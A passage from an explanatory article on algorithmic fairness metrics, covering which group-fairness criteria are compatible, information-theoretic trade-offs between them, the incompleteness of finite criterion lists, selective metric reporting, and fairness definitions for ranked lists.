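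They call a set of criteria possible if the cells can still take a range of values, for a range of base rates in the two groups. All 21 pairs pass this test, as do five of the 35 sets of three, but no set of four does. Seven of the pairs do not belong to any possible set of three. These seven pairs and the five sets of three are the 12 possible sets to which no other criterion can be added.

| Criteria that hold together | When they hold, if base rates differ |
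|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | The system is right equally often about people with and without the outcome |
| Predictive parity, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy | Positive and negative decisions are equally reliable |
| Independence, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | Decisions are unrelated to the outcome |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Any two hold, since they imply the other |
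| Equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates, treatment equality | Any two hold, since they imply the other |

The job site meets the set of definitions in the top row because it correctly classifies 80 per cent of suitable users and 80 per cent of unsuitable users, so its accuracy is 80 per cent for each group. If it correctly classified 90 per cent of suitable users and 70 per cent of unsuitable ones, its accuracy would be 80 per cent for younger users but 77 per cent for older ones.

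The site version that shows the job to only 25 older users satisfies the set of definitions in the next row, because its positive and negative decisions are each right 80 per cent of the time. Defrance and De Bie found this set by numerical search because its equations looked too complicated to interpret. The simple condition in the table follows from the same reasoning about accuracy.

The set of criteria that includes independence is of little practical use. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among experienced workers, 33 per cent would repay on time, compared with 10 per cent of young workers. In both groups, the bank preselects 30 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not. It meets all three criteria, but a lottery would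 do equally well. Many legal frameworks use independence because it needs no record of true outcomes, but Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on it.

Two of the remaining sets contain a redundant criterion, so only two of the five sets of three criteria combine three separate requirements and still allow useful predictions.

Compatibility also depends on the exact version of a criterion. Suppose the site shows the job to 30 users in each group, and it suits 24 of the 30 in each case. Independence and predictive parity both hold, although independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. Predictive parity covers only the users who see the job, while sufficiency also covers those who do not. Among the users who do not see it, the job suits 37 per cent of younger users (26 of 70) but only 16 per cent of older ones (11 of 70), so sufficiency fails.

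*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that independence and separation can both hold under strict conditions when there are more than two classes. Suppose interest in a job is low, medium or high, with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in one group and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the other. A site shows the job to 10, 50 and 90 per cent of users at these levels, whichever group they belong to. This satisfies separation because people with the same interest are treated alike, and independence because the job reaches half of each group. Both criteria hold even though the groups' interest levels are distributed differently and the site's decisions are informative about interest.

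### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Knowing which sets of criteria are compatible doesn't tell us how violations change when no criterion holds exactly. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, measure each violation as mutual information, in bits. If A is the group, Y the outcome and R the decision, the violation is I(A; R) for independence, I(A; R | Y) for separation and I(A; Y | R) for sufficiency.

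They divide the information that the outcome and the decision together give about the group into four parts, none of them negative. Some is unique to the decision and some is unique to the outcome. Some is shared, meaning that either one provides it, and some is synergistic, meaning that it appears only when someone knows both. Then

- independence gap = unique to the decision + shared
- separation gap = unique to the decision + synergistic
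- sufficiency gap = unique to the outcome + synergistic.

Their hiring examples each isolate one part, with two groups of equal size.

| Qualifications and hiring | Information about the group | Criteria violated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal qualifications; the employer hires all of one group and none of the other | 1 bit, unique to the decision | Independence, separation |
| 90% of one group and 10% of the other are qualified; the employer hires exactly the qualified | 0.53 bits, shared | Independence |
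| Half of each group is qualified; the employer hires the qualified from one and the unqualified from the other | 1 bit, synergistic | Separation, sufficiency |
| 90% of one group and 10% of the other are qualified; the employer hires at random | 0.53 bits, unique to the outcome | Sufficiency |

The part unique to the outcome and the shared part add up to I(A; Y), which depends only on the data. If separation holds, the other two parts are zero, so the independence and sufficiency gaps add up to I(A; Y). Reducing one gap then increases the other by the same amount.

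Hamman and Dutta trained a neural network on census data in which gender and income share 0.037 bits of information. When they penalised only the sufficiency gap, it was 0.019 bits. When they also penalised the independence and separation gaps, those two definitions held, but the sufficiency gap rose to 0.037 bits, all the information that gender and income share. A model that predicted the same income for everyone would give the same result, so it doesn't show that the penalties found a useful compromise. The definition of unique information also affects the sizes of the four parts, but not the theorems.

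For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola express the trade-off in ordinary rates. Let ε be the gap between the groups' selection rates, ρ the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates, and p_a and p_b their base rates. In each group,

ε + ρ ≥ |p_a − p_b| × |TPR − FPR|.

TPR and FPR are that group's true and false positive rates, and the difference between them measures how informative the decisions are. On the job site, the right-hand side is 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.09. Separation holds, so ρ is zero, and ε is the difference between 50 and 41 per cent, also 0.09. The site's total gap is therefore the smallest possible for decisions this informative. If the site hid the job from a random half of users, the gap would fall to 4.5 points, but only 40 per cent of suitable users would see the job, down from 80.

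### Why a finite list can miss a difference

All these maps start from a list of named criteria, and that list may be incomplete. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that, if the two groups' data differ, a system that satisfies any finite list of criteria still violates some other criterion. In their framework, a criterion requires the average of some function of people's recorded features to be the same in both groups. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 if the system selects a person and 0 if not.

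The proof represents each group's distribution as a vector, using a method that always gives different distributions different vectors. The difference between the two groups' vectors is δ. Each criterion is a direction v, and the gap it detects is the dot product v · δ. The criterion holds when this gap is zero, which means that v is at right angles to δ. If every criterion on the list holds, δ is at right angles to all of them. But the groups differ, so δ is not zero, and a new criterion that points along δ detects a gap equal to δ's length.

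Suppose a feature can be 0, 1 or 2, with shares of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in one group and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) in the other. Both groups have an average of 1, so a criterion that compares averages holds. Equivalently, the difference in shares, δ = (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2), has a dot product of zero with (0, 1, 2). But a criterion that compares the share of each group with the value 1 fails, because those shares differ by 0.4.

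Two criteria are enough here. If the groups' averages and middle shares both match, their other shares must match too, since each group's shares add up to 1. A feature with d possible values needs d − 1 independent criteria. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so a complete list would be too long to use. For data with infinitely many values, no finite list is complete.

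Longer lists still help. The best m criteria follow the directions in which the pooled data vary most. Under standard assumptions, the largest difference between groups that can remain despite these criteria shrinks in proportion to m^(−αr). The exponent α measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, and r measures how far the groups' difference is concentrated in the high-variance directions. Setting r = 1/2 is valid for any two groups. With that value and α = 2, doubling the number of criteria halves the largest difference that can remain.

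In a test on COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. But these criteria were mathematical combinations of features and may not match any fairness standard a court would recognise. For a calibrated score, satisfying more of the best criteria for separation also forces predictions closer to perfection. This guarantee is weak, since with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 it takes 2,499 criteria to ensure an average error of 0.1 or less.

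### Whether every difference is a possible unfairness

The theorem supports a conclusion about fairness only if every statistical difference between groups counts as possibly unfair, which is doubtful. If younger users listen to more jazz than older ones, a criterion that compares the groups' jazz listening is violated, even though nobody may have been wronged. Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a detected difference matters depends on the application.

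The violated criterion may also have nothing to do with the system. If a site shows the same job to every user, its decisions are identical for both groups, but a criterion is still violated under the theorem because the users' features differ. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude from such reasoning that unfairness originates in the data, not the algorithm. However, a difference in features becomes unfair only if someone gives a reason why it should not exist or should not affect how people are treated.

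A short list of criteria is enough for an evaluator who has a reason to look only at decisions and outcomes. With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, each group's table has four cells, so three independent criteria can establish that the groups' tables are identical. If the base rates differ, the tables cannot be identical. The criteria are then incompatible, but the list is still complete.

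The theorem shows that passing a list of tests cannot prove that a system treats groups identically in every respect. For example, when Wang and colleagues tested each combination of sex and genre, they found a problem that separate tests had missed. But their test was worth adding because women who like horror had a complaint, not merely because it detected a difference.

### Keeping metrics that disagree

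Much of this research looks for a consistent set of criteria. Dai and Xiao argue against that aim, partly because each metric expresses a moral view that some people hold. They also make arguments about knowledge and performance. They compare fairness to Wittgenstein's example of games, which have overlapping features but no single feature in common. Any one metric captures only part of such a concept, so removing metrics until the rest agree loses information.

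They also argue that training on conflicting goals prevents a model from exploiting the weaknesses of a single metric. The evidence is indirect. In one of their examples, a privacy requirement made a medical imaging model 5 per cent better on data from other hospitals and 2 per cent worse on its own test data. Another uses PCGrad, a training method that improved a model for two image tasks. But PCGrad works by reducing conflict between goals, so its success is weak evidence for keeping the conflict, and neither example involves two fairness metrics.

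A developer with many acceptable metrics can choose the most convenient one. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways to make a system look fair. One is to keep the metric but add or remove sensitive attributes until the result looks good. The other is to search for a metric that the system already passes. The job site's owner, for instance, could report separation and equal accuracy but leave out independence and sufficiency. The paper describes countermeasures against this kind of search as still at an early stage.

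Dai and Xiao recommend a "Metric Provenance Sheet" that states what each metric measures, its limitations, and whose values it reflects or omits. A developer could still write the sheet after seeing the results. Requiring acceptable results on every listed metric would help, but the developer might also choose the list. An outside body would need to choose the metrics and set the thresholds for acceptable results before testing.

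Publishing every metric would prevent selective reporting but not settle which results are acceptable. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare selective reporting to greenwashing, in which a company reports only the environmental figures that make it look good. They propose deciding what purpose fairness serves in a given setting, then deriving a metric from that purpose. The purpose might be consistent procedure in law or access to services in healthcare. This makes the choice of metric easier to challenge, because the developer has to defend the reason for it as well as the number. Developers can still use several metrics if the people affected have different but legitimate claims.

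### Equivalents for ranked lists

The maps of compatible criteria cover classification, not ranking. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) is the closest counterpart to FACT for ranking. It expresses several definitions of fairness as constraints on exposure and maximises the ranking's usefulness to the user under those constraints. The method solves for the probability that each item appears in each position. Exposure is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so many constraints on it are linear.

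*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes a constraint that makes each group's exposure proportional to its average utility. Suppose two groups have one song each, with relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the two ranking positions have exposure weights of 1 and 0.63. Equal exposure requires the more relevant song to come first half the time, while proportional exposure requires 70 per cent. The two definitions conflict whenever the groups' average relevance differs, much as fairness criteria in classification conflict when base rates differ.

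A single ranking definition can also be impossible to meet. If two items scored 0.9 and 0.5, proportional exposure would require the first to get 1.8 times as much exposure as the second, but first place gets only 1.59 times as much as second place. In classification, by contrast, independence, separation and sufficiency can each hold alone.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that exposure-based fairness can produce a lot of envy, meaning that an item would benefit more from another item's places than from its own. Suppose two users each see one song. The first user would click on song A with probability 0.4 and song B with probability 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. Both songs have the same total relevance, so exposure-based fairness requires that each be shown once. Showing A to the first user and B to the second gives the most expected clicks. Exposure is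 then perfectly fair, but A gets 0.4 expected clicks, while it would get 0.6 in B's place and 0.5 if the songs were assigned at random.

Definitions of fairness in rankings also differ on when a system may make up for an unfair position. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) contrasts exposure-based definitions with probability-based ones, which apply a statistical test at every place in the list. If half the candidates are women, random selection would give the first six places all to men 1.6 per cent of the time. Such a list would fail a test at the 5 per cent level, even if the next list gave the first six places to women and evened out the exposure.

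Ferrara notes that it can matter whether a metric uses differences or ratios. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) gives the example of two candidates from different groups who are ranked at random. The average exposure difference is 0, which is ideal, but the average exposure ratio is 1.11, when the ideal is 1. An evaluator who averages ratios over many lists would therefore find bias in random rankings that favour neither group.

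Some limits on rankings arise even when no definitions conflict. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that when a task is unavoidably harder for one group, equal results require an average loss at least as high as the lowest that group can achieve. The proof covers any non-negative loss, including ranking errors. If the best achievable nDCG were 0.6 for new users and 0.9 for everyone else, equal quality would limit both groups to an average of at most 0.6.

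FACT's method could be extended to some combinations of user and item fairness. Expected nDCG, like exposure, is a weighted sum of the probabilities that items appear at particular ranks. A solver could therefore test whether a given recommender can meet a set of minimums for users and items, as in the arXiv prototype. The result would depend on the catalogue, the users' tastes and the rank weights, so definitions that are compatible on one service might not be on another.
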